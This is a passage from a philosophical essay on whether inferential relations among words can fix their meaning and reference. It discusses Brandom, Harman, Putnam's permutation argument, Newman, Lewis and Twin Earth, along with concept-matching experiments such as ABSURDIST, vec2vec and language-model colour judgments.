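- Exit: she decides "I'll go round it" and walks round the trunk. She ends with an action and not with another sentence.

Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are. Entry moves are the most puzzling, since rules usually apply to what people choose to do, and Ana doesn't choose to see a tree. Sellars's best answer is that a report doesn't have to be an action to be correct. It can be correct because it is an instance of a habit that a community has good reason to encourage.

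Brandom uses an imaginary culture to explain how a step from an oak to a belief can be part of an inferential role, though it may seem odd to call it that. In this culture, white is the colour of death and people avoid anything associated with death, so their word for white links seeing a white thing to staying away from it. Neither the white thing nor the staying away is a sentence, but anyone who uses the word accepts that the first is a good reason for the second, and a critic could dispute this just as one disputes an inference. We would apply "white" to the same things but wouldn't avoid them, so our word means something slightly different.

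Entry moves also help explain why Ana's report about the plastic tree was a mistake. Her inferences from "that is a tree" are the same whether the thing is real or plastic, but the entry move is correct only in the presence of a tree. One can still ask why it requires a tree and not just something that looks like one. The inferentialist can reply that Ana withdraws her report when she feels plastic, which shows that she doesn't count plastic trees as trees. This reply works well for ordinary fakes, but it doesn't deal with a fake that would pass every test Ana knows how to carry out.

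### What the parrot lacks

Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has several times introduced his view of mind and language by asking how a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red differs from a person who makes the same noise on the same occasions.

In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation to the Arguments*, Brandom supposes that the parrot distinguishes red things from others as accurately as the person does. He thinks knowledge of the world is impossible without some ability to respond differently to different things. But this ability is very common. Iron has it, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so does a land mine.

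According to Brandom, the person who says "that's red" also endorses a claim, which other people can ask her to defend. She knows how the claim is inferentially connected to others: "it's scarlet" supports it, it supports "it's coloured", and it rules out "it's green". A bystander may infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot doesn't make that inference.

A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red" and to shake its head at "green". These few links would look like inferences, but it would be natural to say that the parrot had only learned more tricks. Brandom can explain why, because he holds that a speaker must also be answerable to others for what it says. A theorist who describes roles without norms must explain the difference between the parrot and a person by how many connections each has and what those connections do for it. The parrot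 is therefore good evidence that reliable responses aren't enough for meaning, but it doesn't show what else is needed.

Brandom uses the same two abilities to explain the apparent certainty that made sense data attractive. He takes the explanation from Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue ones. After the shop installs electric lights, John begins to call ties green that turn out to be blue outside. He learns to say "it looks green" under the lights, though he still feels inclined to say "it's green". According to Brandom, John has the same trained response as before but is holding back the claim that usually goes with it, not reporting on a green patch in his mind. He can't be wrong about how the tie looks, because he hasn't claimed anything. Nobody could learn "looks green" before "is green", since they would have no claim to hold back.

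This explains well why it is safer for Ana to say "it looks like a tree" than "it is a tree". It is less plausible that her remark leaves out her experience altogether, and some critics complain that Brandom reduces seeing to a disposition to form beliefs. Sellars did include sensations in his account. He thought they were links in the causal chain from red things to the word "red", although the word doesn't refer to them.

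### Weak, strong and hyperinferentialism

Inferentialists who bring in perception and action are making a different claim from those who don't. Brandom separates three claims, all of which concern the inferences people ought to make and not the ones they happen to make:

| View | Claim | What it implies for "tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak inferentialism | Inferential connections among sentences are necessary for their content. If none of them were as they are, the sentence would mean something else. | A word that didn't support "it is a plant", or any of the other inferences we draw from "tree", would not mean tree. |
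| Strong inferentialism | Inferential connections, broadly construed, are sufficient to determine content. | The inferences give "tree" its meaning together with the right way to apply it to what one sees and to act on it. |
| Hyperinferentialism | Inferential connections, narrowly construed, are sufficient to determine content. | Inferences from sentence to sentence would give "tree" its meaning even if nobody could recognise a tree. |

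The narrow construal includes only correct inferences in which the sentence is a premise or a conclusion. The broad construal adds inferences that are good because of what the words mean rather than their logical form, such as the inference from "the oak is east of the pond" to "the pond is west of the oak". It also adds incompatibilities, such as the one between "square" and "triangular". Most importantly, it adds the link between the circumstances in which people correctly apply a word and the consequences of applying it, even when these are perceptions and actions.

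Brandom accepts strong inferentialism. He thinks weak inferentialism is true but unhelpful, since even someone who explains meaning by reference can agree that a sentence with different referents would support different inferences. He accepts hyperinferentialism for logical words, but finds it extremely implausible for a word like "red", because people's ability to apply the word to red things just by looking is essential to its use.

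Whether inferential role alone could give "tree" its meaning therefore depends on what the role includes. A weak inferentialist doesn't claim that it could. A hyperinferentialist says that it could without perception, so Harnad's example of learning Chinese from a dictionary is an objection to this view, at least if the dictionary records every good inference. A strong inferentialist can agree with Harnad about the dictionary. For Brandom, "alone" means only that nothing needs to be added once the role includes seeing trees and walking round them. Brandom's theory as it stands therefore doesn't support the claim that a text-only system's words have meaning, although Reto Gubelmann has drawn on Brandom to argue that the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models.

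Some words don't need their own entry move. Brandom calls a word theoretical if people can apply it only by inference, and he allows that a language might have no such words. But he rules out a language made up only of observation reports, because no report in it could be a reason for anything.

### Harman's long-arm roles

Gilbert Harman defended a similar view without Brandom's norms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Harman as a naturalist about inferential roles and Brandom as a normativist. In *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), Harman holds that words get their meanings from the thoughts and concepts people can use them to express. On his theory, thoughts get their contents from their component concepts, and concepts get theirs from their functional role in a person's psychology. That role includes relations to things in the world, including past and future things.

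Harman is concerned with how people use concepts to think, not with how they communicate. You could invent a notation to solve a problem, mean something definite by each symbol and never show it to anyone. He also assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole beliefs. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has no regular use in anybody's life, but it has content because the concepts in it are useful elsewhere.

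Perception contributes more to the roles of some concepts than others. Colour concepts depend heavily on it, but even green has some inferential role, since people can infer from the colour that certain fruits are unripe. Inference is more important for shapes and numbers, although people can also see triangles and count the things in front of them. The concept of a quark may have no role in perception, unless physicists use it when they look at certain diagrams. Harman wonders whether perception contributes even to "not", since a person can see that Pierre is not in the café. "Tree" presumably falls in the middle. People recognise trees by looking, draw many conclusions about them, and plant them for shade they expect decades later.

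Block calls roles of this kind long-arm roles because they extend to the things a person perceives and acts on, while short-arm roles stop at the skin. Harman thinks that short-arm roles don't make sense as an account of the mind, because what a psychological state does for an animal usually concerns its surroundings. Pain, for example, works as an alarm, and one can't tell from an alarm's wiring whether it is meant to warn of fire or burglars. He describes roles relative to an environment that he presumes to be normal, an idea he also applies to the imaginary planet Twin Earth. This lets him classify Ana's mistake. In a normal environment, trees prompt people to think "that is a tree", and the plastic one is an exception.

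Long-arm roles also answer an objection Fodor made to theories inspired by computers. If meaning were a matter of searching a memory and rearranging symbols, Fodor said, then the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" might as well be a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library. Someone who followed them would find only more words, not Napoleon or Waterloo. Block replies that long-arm roles include causal chains that run outside the machine, so a word's role can connect it to things in the world as well as to other words.

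But anyone who gives this reply concedes much to Harnad. If the role of "tree" includes trees, then relations among symbols are not enough to give the word its meaning, which was his point about purely symbolic systems. Block observes that Harman's long-arm roles include much of what two-factor theorists use to explain reference. In another article, from 1987, Block argued that the two kinds of theory don't differ in substance. He says that one could treat a causal or biological theory of reference as a partial description of a word's role. In that case, it makes little difference whether we say that role or causes fix reference.

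Harman and Brandom still disagree with anyone who thinks that a causal connection is enough, because the parrot has one. Their theories explain what the person can do with the word that the parrot can't, but not which part of the causal chain the word refers to. When Ana sees an oak, light bounces off one side of the trunk and produces a pattern on her retina. All of these help cause her to say "tree", but the word refers only to the oak. Including her actions helps, since she walks round the oak and not round the light. But she would also walk round a steel copy, for the same reasons. Harman could answer that steel copies aren't part of the normal environment, but he would then need a way to decide what is normal that doesn't depend on what "tree" refers to. Harnad's complaint about connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" applies here too, because the term "long-arm role" indicates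 where to look for the right connection but doesn't specify what it is.

### Whether experience can be a reason

Sellars's attack on the Given implies that sensations can cause beliefs but cannot be reasons for them. John McDowell objected in a 1994 book that a view of this kind can cut thought off from the world. If only a belief can justify another belief, and the world merely causes some of them, then the world never gives Ana a reason to believe one thing rather than another. A tree in the field might cause her to believe it is there, but so might a blow to the head. He compared thinking without rational constraint from experience to a wheel spinning without friction, and doubted that such thinking would be about anything.

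McDowell's solution is that people already use concepts when they have experiences. Ana sees that there is a tree, and the fact she sees is her reason for believing it. This does not bring back the Given, because Ana had to learn what trees are before she could have this experience. In *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, McDowell (2019) argues that Sellars was attacking only traditional empiricism, which holds that experience yields knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. Sellars's essay gives this reading some support, since he saw some truth in the claim that knowledge rests on observation reports, provided one adds that the reports also rest on general knowledge. He wrote that science is rational because it can put any claim in jeopardy, "though not all at once".

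A different answer can be drawn from Brandom's account. He holds that using a language requires both inferences and entry moves, and that inferences without entry moves would be empty. On this view, a system of beliefs could not be meaningful before it made contact with the world. This contact also constrains what people believe. If Ana knocks on the trunk and hears it ring, she may think "that's steel" whether she wants to or not. This is incompatible with "that is a tree", so she now has a reason to give up one of the two beliefs.

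Brandom's answer explains how the world can correct people's beliefs. McDowell could still object that it makes Ana too much like a measuring instrument, because her reports are reliable but she has nothing in view that makes them right. This is a serious objection to Brandom's theory of knowledge. But McDowell's alternative explains reference no better. An experience of seeing that there is a tree is already about a tree, so McDowell assumes the relation that Harnad asked about.

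### Whether inference presupposes reference

Fodor and Lepore think Brandom has the explanation backwards. Good inferences preserve truth, and whether "that is a tree" is true depends on how the sentence relates to the world. People can understand endlessly many new sentences, which they could not do unless a sentence's truth depended on what its words refer to. In the simplest cases, words refer to objects. So anyone who uses the idea of a good inference already assumes truth, reference and objects, and can't then use inference to explain them.

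Fodor and Lepore make the same objection to Brandom's definition of incompatibility in terms of commitment and entitlement. They say that two claims are incompatible when, necessarily, one is false if the other is true. On their view, people lose their entitlement to a claim because of facts about truth, so entitlement can't be the more basic idea. They also see no special advantage in Brandom's appeal to norms, since truth is already what people ought to aim at in their beliefs.

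Brandom grants that there is no inference without reference, so he isn't trying to build reference out of roles that lack it. He calls his project expressive rather than reductive. He wants to explain, in terms of inference, what people are doing when they say that a word refers to something. Fodor and Lepore respond that even if role and content always go together, it doesn't follow that role comes first. All sisters are siblings, but that doesn't show that either concept is built out of the other. They are right, but the link between inference and truth doesn't show that truth comes first either. Deciding between the two views depends on whether Brandom can give the explanation he promises.

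Brandom begins by trying to identify the words that stand for objects from the way they behave in inferences. If replacing "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens" is a good inference, so is the reverse. But "this is red" supports "this is coloured" and not the other way round. Brandom proposes that names never have this one-way relation. Fodor and Lepore offer a counterexample: "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the reverse. Brandom answers that, to be a counterexample, the one-way relation would have to hold in every sentence, and "Peter has never set foot in Magdalen" doesn't imply "Peter has never set foot in Oxford". He is right about the example, but his test shows at most that "Oxford" behaves as names do, not that it names Oxford.

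Brandom next explains the words "of" and "about". When Ana mistakes a horse for a deer, Ben can say that she believes of that horse that it is a deer. Brandom thinks "it is a deer" expresses Ana's commitment, while "that horse" expresses Ben's. On his account, we say what someone is talking about by combining her claim with our own view of the facts. Fodor and Lepore object that Ben's report would stay true if he used any other correct description of the animal, including one he would reject. If thieves stole the horse from his neighbour, Ana has a belief about the stolen horse, whatever Ben thinks. Brandom could say that Ben ought to accept the description, but Fodor and Lepore reply that only God could satisfy a norm that required people to know every true description of a thing.

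That reply isn't decisive, since Brandom holds that people's commitments often go beyond what they know. A more basic difficulty is that Ben can say what Ana's thought is about only because his own words "that horse" refer to the animal. Someone else could report what Ben is talking about, but she too would have to use words that refer to the horse. Each report explains one person's reference by relying on another person's. The series can stop when somebody looks at the horse, but then an entry move connects the word with the animal, not an inference from one sentence to another.

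## Whether relations among words can fix what the words refer to

Ben can report what Ana is talking about only because his own words already refer to something. A whole language might not need this starting point, because with enough inferential relations to other words, "tree" might be able to refer to only one kind of thing, much as a crossword with enough crossing letters has only one solution. Hilary Putnam argued that no number of relations is enough. In his permutation argument, he claimed that one can systematically swap the things words refer to while every true sentence stays true and every good inference stays good. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, finds earlier versions of the argument in Gottlob Frege in 1893 and Rudolf Carnap in 1928.

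### Three objects and six interpretations

An imaginary world contains only an oak (a), a boulder (b) and a robin (c), with the robin sitting on the oak. Its language has four words besides logical ones like "not" and "something". "Tree" applies to a, "stone" to b and "bird" to c. "Sits on" applies only to the pair (c, a), in that order. So "a bird sits on a tree" is true, and "a stone sits on a tree" is false.

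A permutation sends each object to an object, never sending two to the same one. Three objects have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations, if we count the one that leaves everything in place. Each gives a new interpretation of the language when we apply it to everything the words refer to:

| Permutation | "tree" | "stone" | "bird" | "sits on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | a | b | c | (c, a) |
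| Exchange oak and boulder | b | a | c | (c, b) |
| Exchange oak and robin | c | b | a | (a, c) |
| Exchange boulder and robin | a | c | b | (b, a) |
| Oak to boulder, boulder to robin, robin to oak | b | c | a | (a, b) |
| Oak to robin, robin to boulder, boulder to oak | c | a | b | (b, c) |

Suppose we swap the oak and the boulder in what our words refer to. "Tree" now refers to the boulder, "bird" still refers to the robin, and "sits on" applies to the robin and the boulder. "A bird sits on a tree" is still true, even though the robin isn't on the boulder, because "sits on" now means whatever relation holds of that pair alone.

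This works for every sentence, for reasons one can check step by step:

- "This sits on that" is true of the new objects exactly when it was true of the old ones, because we moved the pairs along with the objects.
- The truth of a sentence containing "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, and those haven't changed.
- "Something sits on a tree" was true because some object made it true. That object's replacement now does the same job. "Everything" works the same way, because the permutation leaves no object out.

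An inference is unsafe if it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Since no sentence changes its truth value, every safe inference stays safe. "It is a tree, so it is not a stone" holds in all six interpretations because none of them assigns "tree" and "stone" to the same object.

Inferentialists could object that a good inference must also hold in imagined cases, as Sellars required. As Button explains it, Putnam's answer is to permute the objects in every possible situation. Each sentence keeps its truth value in each situation, so these inferences still hold. Vann McGee replied that a name such as "Ajax" has to refer to the same individual in every situation where he exists, and that permuting each situation separately would give the name different bearers. This requirement rules out many permutations, but it concerns what names refer to, so someone who knew only the inferences could not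 check whether an interpretation met it.

The new interpretation doesn't even have to use the original objects. By the completeness theorem of logic, any consistent list of sentences is true of the natural numbers under some interpretation. Everything botanists believe could be true if "tree" applied to certain numbers and "taller than" to certain pairs of them.

### How many anchors the words need

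Now suppose something outside the sentences attaches "tree" to the oak. Two of the six interpretations fit this, the original and the one that exchanges the boulder and the robin. If something also attaches "stone" to the boulder, only the original remains. "Bird" doesn't need an anchor like these, since the robin is the only object left. With ten words for ten objects, there would be 3,628,800 possible interpretations, and nine anchors would leave one. The counting is different in practice, because real words apply to many things, and exchanging trees with one another doesn't change which things "tree" applies to. But a few anchors can still rule out many interpretations, because the relations among words extend their effect to the rest of the language.

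The result is therefore much worse for hyperinferentialists than for strong inferentialists. Brandom and Harman count the step from seeing an oak to "that is a tree" as part of the role of "tree", and this step could anchor the word if it really reaches the oak. Hyperinferentialists lack this anchor because they count only relations among sentences. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) accepts that one can permute contents without changing any inferential role, which is one reason he holds that a few basic concepts get their content without inference.

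However, fixing the meaning of one relation can settle reference as fully as anchoring two objects. Suppose that no object has an anchor, but that "sits on" means sitting on. It must then apply to the robin and the oak, in that order. A permutation that respects this must leave the robin and the oak where they are, and so the boulder too, which leaves only the original interpretation.

This succeeds because sitting on gives each object a different place in the pattern. The robin sits on something, the oak has something sitting on it, and neither is true of the boulder. Nearness would not distinguish the robin from the oak. If the robin is near the oak, the oak is near the robin, so exchanging the two leaves the relation unchanged, and two interpretations remain.

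Adding more sentences about "sits on", such as "nothing sits on itself" or "what sits on a thing is above it", won't make the phrase mean sitting on. The permutations keep those sentences true too, by changing what "above" refers to.

### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had found the same difficulty in a different debate. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell proposed that people know only the structure of the world beyond their experience. On his view, when someone hears notes of different pitches, the causes of the notes must form a series that corresponds to the pitches, but we can't know what the causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compares such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

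Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two things stand in the first system's relation exactly when their partners stand in the second's. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line whenever those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even if being joined by a line doesn't resemble knowing someone.

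Newman objected that if all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, then we know nothing about it except how many things it contains. For any collection with the right number of members, we can list pairs of members in the required pattern, and being a pair on that list is a relation with the required structure. In the three-object world, "sits on" relates just one object to one other. Six relations have that structure, one for each ordered pair of distinct objects, whatever the objects are.

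Russell could have answered that a list isn't a real relation. Newman replied that relations that are more than lists are easy to find. If we name some objects with Greek letters and others with Roman letters, then having names from different alphabets is a real relation between objects, though a trivial one. By choosing the names, we can give the relation the structure we want. Russell would then have to claim that the world's true relation is an important one, and that importance is a basic feature of things, which Newman thought absurd.

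Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and not merely know that there is one. He suggested that this might be causal proximity, meaning that two events happen next to each other. Russell conceded the point, but *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that he could already answer it, because he held that people perceive some relations. That is a good answer for relations that people can perceive. But Newman still worried that people would learn about proximity from their own experiences and then have to stretch the idea to cover atoms.

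Putnam gave this worry a precise form in 1980. He granted that observation words such as "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything humans could observe. But two molecules can also touch, and the observable cases don't settle when "touches" applies to molecules. Putnam then considered an ideal scientific theory that fits every observation. The theory can be interpreted so that it is true and its words for observable things refer to those things, while its other words refer to whatever makes the theory true. The theory and the observations would then not fix what "electron" refers to. If perception gave people only sensations, as the sense-datum theorists held, the same would be true of "cat" and "dog".

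### Lewis and natural properties

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) begins with a case in which descriptions do fix reference. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and uses the name to refer to whoever did them. As with "force" and "mass", this works because other words already have their meanings. Global descriptivism, as Lewis calls it, tries to introduce every word at once, by saying that our words refer to whatever makes our whole theory of the world true. A hyperinferentialist who wants reference to come from inferential role ends up very close to this view.

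As a result, our theory can hardly be false. If it is consistent and the world contains enough things, some interpretation will make it true, and according to the proposal that interpretation is the right one. Lewis compared this to a man who meets every counterexample by saying that he meant his words in a sense that allows none. Putnam took the argument to show that it makes no sense to suppose that even an ideal theory might be false. Lewis thought it obvious that a theory can be false, so he took the same argument to refute global descriptivism. Lewis seems right, because "A stone sits on a bird" is false in the three-object world, and we can't change that by declaring that our words mean whatever would make it true.

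Something besides our sentences must therefore limit what words can refer to. Lewis, following G. H. Merrill, proposes that some classes of things are more natural than others. Silver things resemble one another, for example, in a way that the coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe do not. The more natural a class or relation is, the better suited it is to be a referent, and the correct interpretation is the one that best balances naturalness against making people's beliefs true. Naturalness in this sense is close to the "importance" that Newman found absurd. Lewis defends it by arguing that physicists already claim to discover which properties are basic, such as mass and charge. The classes of cats and pencils are less natural than these, but their definitions in terms of basic properties are far shorter than a random class would need.

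If we exchange the referents of "oak" and "boulder" in the three-object world, each noun still refers to something perfectly natural. But "sits on" must then apply to the robin and the boulder, even though the robin isn't on the boulder. No ordinary relation seems to hold of just that pair, so Lewis can reject the interpretation. His preference for natural referents excludes it mainly because of the relation, as it should if fixing what "sits on" refers to is enough to fix everything else.

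But if we exchange the oak and the robin, "bird" refers to the oak, "tree" refers to the robin, and "sits on" applies to the oak and the robin, in that order. A natural relation does hold of that pair, because the oak holds up the robin. "A bird sits on a tree" then means that an oak holds up a robin, and this interpretation is no less natural than the original. Lewis's preference by itself is not enough to choose between the two.

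A second interpretation is less likely to be natural throughout in a larger and more varied world. Suppose there are ten robins and two oaks. A permutation never changes how many things a word applies to, so "bird" must still apply to ten things. If a permutation changes which things those are, "bird" will apply to a mixture, such as the two oaks and eight of the robins, which is not a natural class.

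The proposal also helps with Ana's plastic tree. Living trees have much more in common with one another than with plastic copies, so "tree" is more likely to refer to the trees than to everything that looks like one at dusk. Unlike Harman, Lewis doesn't need to say which environment is normal. Button objects that the idea sounds like an article of faith. It is unclear what makes one class more natural than another or how we could find out, and nothing guarantees a single best interpretation. Lewis accepts some of this. He expects moderate indeterminacy, and suspects that "rabbit" fits rabbits only slightly better than it fits brief stages of a rabbit's life.

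If Lewis is right, inferences between sentences could come close to fixing reference without any particular contact between speakers and trees, which is the best hope a hyperinferentialist has. But this also depends on some classes being more natural than others, which is not a matter of inference. Nobody infers anything from the naturalness of a class, and the inferences would be the same if all classes were equally natural.

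### "Just more theory"

Putnam had a general reply to anyone who proposed a further constraint on reference. One such proposal is that "tree" refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to people's uses of the word. Putnam answered that putting this into our theory of the world "is just adding more theory". The new sentences contain the words "causes" and "refers", and a permutation can reinterpret those along with all the others. If "tree" refers to boulders under the new interpretation, then "causes" refers to a different relation that boulders do have to the word, so the sentence "'tree' refers to what causes its use" is still true. One could give the same reply to a constraint that uses the word "natural".

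This would be a good reply to someone who proposed to fix reference by asserting the sentence, but Lewis points out that nobody needs to propose that. The constraint is that a correct interpretation must conform to the causal relation or to the natural classes, not that it must make our statement of the constraint true. Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, and it would do so even if nobody had a word for heat or if "heat" meant something else. Likewise, if oaks cause Ana to say "tree" in the way that matters for reference, they do so whatever "causes" refers to.

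Lewis also explains why Putnam's reply seems so hard to beat. The defender of determinate reference has to state a constraint in words, and the sceptic can always ask how those words got their reference. Repeating the answer looks like begging the question, and a different answer invites the same challenge, so by these rules the sceptic always wins. But, as Lewis says, "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". The defender may lose the argument and still have correctly described the constraint that gives the description its meaning.

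Putnam and Lewis disagree more deeply about whether people decide what their words refer to. Putnam wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If he is right, any constraint on reference is something people say or think, and so part of the theory after all. Lewis holds that what people say and think doesn't settle how reference works, let alone what they refer to. This seems right for children, who use "tree" for trees long before they could intend causes or natural classes to fix its reference.

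Putnam didn't conclude that words lack determinate referents. He thought the mistake was to suppose that we could specify the whole use of a language and still have to look for its interpretation. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he wrote. In his view, people understand a language when they have mastered the procedures for verifying its sentences, and for them it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats and not dogs. Inferentialists may welcome this, but verifying "that is a cat" involves looking at the animal, so the use Putnam has in mind includes more than inferences between sentences. And Harnad's question was how a system's marks come to have such a use.

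### Matching two systems from the inside

The permutation argument suggests that relations among words do very little to fix what the words refer to, but experiments in matching conceptual systems suggest that they do a surprising amount. In these experiments, a computer program receives two sets of concepts, words or colours, and information about how the members within each set are related. It has to work out which member of one set goes with which member of the other, without being given any of the matches.

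Suppose Ana rates how different things are from one another. She gives tree and stone a 6, tree and bird a 4, and stone and bird a 9. A speaker of an unknown language rates the things that its words X, Y and Z stand for, and gives X and Y an 8, Y and Z a 6, and X and Z a 3. Of the six ways to pair the words, the closest match is X as "bird", Y as "stone" and Z as "tree", for which the two sets of ratings differ by a total of 2. Every other pairing gives a total of at least 6. So we can get a best guess at the translation from the ratings alone, even though only one rating matches exactly. If Ana had rated birds and stones as equally different from trees, we could not have used the ratings to tell "bird" from "stone".

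In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) developed a program of this kind, ABSURDIST, to pair the concepts of people whose beliefs differ. In their example, Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores, while John thinks they grow from seeds. They wanted to answer Fodor's objection that holists can't appeal to similar meanings without assuming that some meanings are shared.

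ABSURDIST avoids that assumption by considering all the pairings together. Two pairings support each other when the two concepts in Joan's system are about as similar to each other as their partners in John's are. Pairings compete when they would give one concept two partners. The program strengthens and weakens pairings until a consistent set remains. Goldstone and Rogosky found that similarities within each system can be enough for a translation. This is a good answer to Fodor, because the program doesn't assume that any belief or concept is shared. They also found that internal and external information strengthen each other. Indiana University's *Making Comparisons*, a summary of this research, describes the improvement from external information as dramatic. External information can include perception, but also labels or hints from a teacher.

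Similarity runs both ways, so it leaves more room for confusion than a one-way relation such as "sits on". *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extends the program to handle several kinds of relation at once, including one-way relations.

In 2017, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and their colleagues applied the idea to real languages, translating words without any translated texts or bilingual dictionary. Using a separate collection of text in each language, they gave every word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words that occur in similar contexts had similar lists. They treated each list as a point in space and looked for a rotation that would lay one language's points over the other's. To find it, they trained a neural network to tell which language a point had come from, while adjusting the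 rotation to make this harder. They then used the most reliable matches to refine the rotation. The program's top-ranked translation was right for about four in five test words from English to Spanish, but for only about one in three from English to Chinese.

Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found much worse failures in 2018. The method got almost nothing right between English and Finnish or Estonian. It also failed between English and Spanish when the two collections of text covered different subjects. It became much more reliable when the researchers gave it a few starting pairs of words spelled the same in both languages.

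In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love tried matching a system of concepts built from text with others built from images and sounds. Each system was based on which things tend to occur together in its source. When more of the concepts in two systems were paired correctly, the similarities among concepts in one system tended to agree better with those in the other. Matching was easier with more concepts and more systems, and the concepts that children learn early were especially easy to match. The correct pairing therefore tends to stand out from the wrong ones, but finding it among all the possible pairings is harder than recognizing it.

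Genji Kawakita and colleagues collected people's judgments of how similar 93 colours look, and then matched one group's colours with another's by optimal transport. This method can match each colour partly with several colours in the other group, and it adjusts the matches until the distances between colours in one group agree as closely as possible with the distances between their partners. For groups with typical colour vision, it correctly matched red with red and green with green. It could not match the colours of colour-blind people with those of people with typical vision. In a 2024 study, the researchers also matched typical human judgments closely with those of the language model GPT-4, and less closely with those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

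In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues matched the embeddings that different language models give to whole passages of text. They trained their program, vec2vec, on embeddings from two models, but never on the same passage from both. It learned to translate each model's embeddings into a common form and back, while keeping passages that were close together in one model close together in the other. For the best pairs of models, it picked the right counterpart for almost every passage out of thousands. It did less well with a model trained on images and their captions, and its training was unstable.

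### What a match leaves open

Goldstone and Rogosky begin their paper with a scene from Eugène Ionesco's play *The Bald Soprano*. Mr and Mrs Martin each have a pretty two-year-old daughter called Alice with one white eye and one red eye, and they wonder whether the two Alices might be the same girl. Their descriptions match, but looking at the children shows that they are different girls. The maid later explains that Mr Martin's daughter has a white right eye, while Mrs Martin's has a red one.

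The experiments also don't determine what words refer to, because they pair members of one system with members of another, while the permutation argument concerns the relation between a system and the world. Suppose a program correctly matches Ana's "tree" with the word Z. If we apply one permutation to both languages, so that both words refer to the boulder, neither speaker's ratings change and the program finds the same match. A perfect dictionary between the two languages would therefore be compatible with all six interpretations of the pair.

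The programs also assume that difference in one system corresponds to difference in the other. This is like being told what "sits on" means, which the permutation argument doesn't allow. If the program didn't know this and took the speaker's high numbers to mean that two things were alike, X and Y would be the most similar pair and would have to be Ana's tree and bird. The best translation would then make Y "tree" and Z "stone", although Y was "stone" before. If the program could choose any relation among X, Y and Z to correspond to Ana's ratings, every pairing would fit equally well, which is Newman's objection again. Researchers can reasonably assume that similarity corresponds to similarity because they built both systems by the same method or asked both groups the same question, but this knowledge comes from outside the systems.

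The matches are too good to be luck, since 93 colours have more possible pairings than there are atoms in the observable universe. The two systems have similar patterns because the same world shaped both. People with typical vision have similar eyes and live among things that reflect light in the same ways, and English and Spanish speakers write about the same rain, bread and relatives. The failures support this explanation, since they occurred when one group had different eyes and when the texts were about different things.

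Someone who already has some words that refer can therefore learn a great deal from relations among words. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, whom Goldstone and Rogosky quote, said that one could replace every name in Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, with a code such as G001 and still work out the original names "using our knowledge of the world". Harnad's decipherers use such knowledge to read ancient texts, but a learner with no first language has none to use.

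Matching words with images, as Roads and Love did, seems to give that learner a way to connect words to the world, because images come from the world and not from other words. If the relations between "tree" and other words match the relations between a certain cluster of images and other images, the word gains a connection with seeing trees. But an image in a computer or a pattern in Ana's visual system is also a state with relations to other states, and one can permute what those states are about as easily as what words are about. A permutation can't change where the patterns came from, though. Trees, not boulders, produced the images in that cluster and prompted most of the sentences containing "tree".

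## Causal history and biological function as anchors of reference

Many philosophers think that a word's history fixes what it refers to, even when speakers don't know that history. They call this view externalism because it places part of what fixes reference outside the speaker's head. It spread in the 1970s, mainly through thought experiments in which people who reason in the same way refer to different things.

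### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, which he abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. Suppose it is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Ana and her double, Twin Ana, both infer from "that is water" that it will quench thirst and put out fires, and neither could tell the two liquids apart. Putnam held that Ana's word nevertheless refers to H₂O and Twin Ana's to XYZ. If Ana travelled to Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "that is water", she would be wrong.

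Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that "water" referred to H₂O even before chemists worked out its composition, because the chemists discovered something about water and did not change what the word meant. This is plausible, although it is less obvious that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and people went on calling both of them jade. So whether a word picks out a single underlying substance seems to depend partly on what its speakers are prepared to infer from a discovery. But Ana and Twin Ana have the same habits of inference. These may determine that "water" refers to whatever substance fills the local lakes, but not which substance that is.

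The Twin Earth thought experiment counts against any theory on which inferences between sentences fix reference. It also counts against short-arm roles, which include nothing outside the speaker's body. It doesn't refute Harman's theory, because his long-arm roles include the liquid that Ana drinks.

Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Suppose Ben can't either. He believes that both are large trees that lose their leaves in autumn, and that no elm is a beech, so he treats the two words alike in his reasoning. But if he points at an elm and says "this is a beech", he says something false. Putnam's explanation is that Ben defers to experts and uses "beech" for whatever botanists would call a beech. Inferentialists can accept this if they base a word's role on how the community uses it rather than on how Ben does, because botanists do draw different conclusions from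 "elm" and "beech". Twin Earth is harder for them, since in 1750 neither planet had an expert to defer to.

### Trees on a treeless planet

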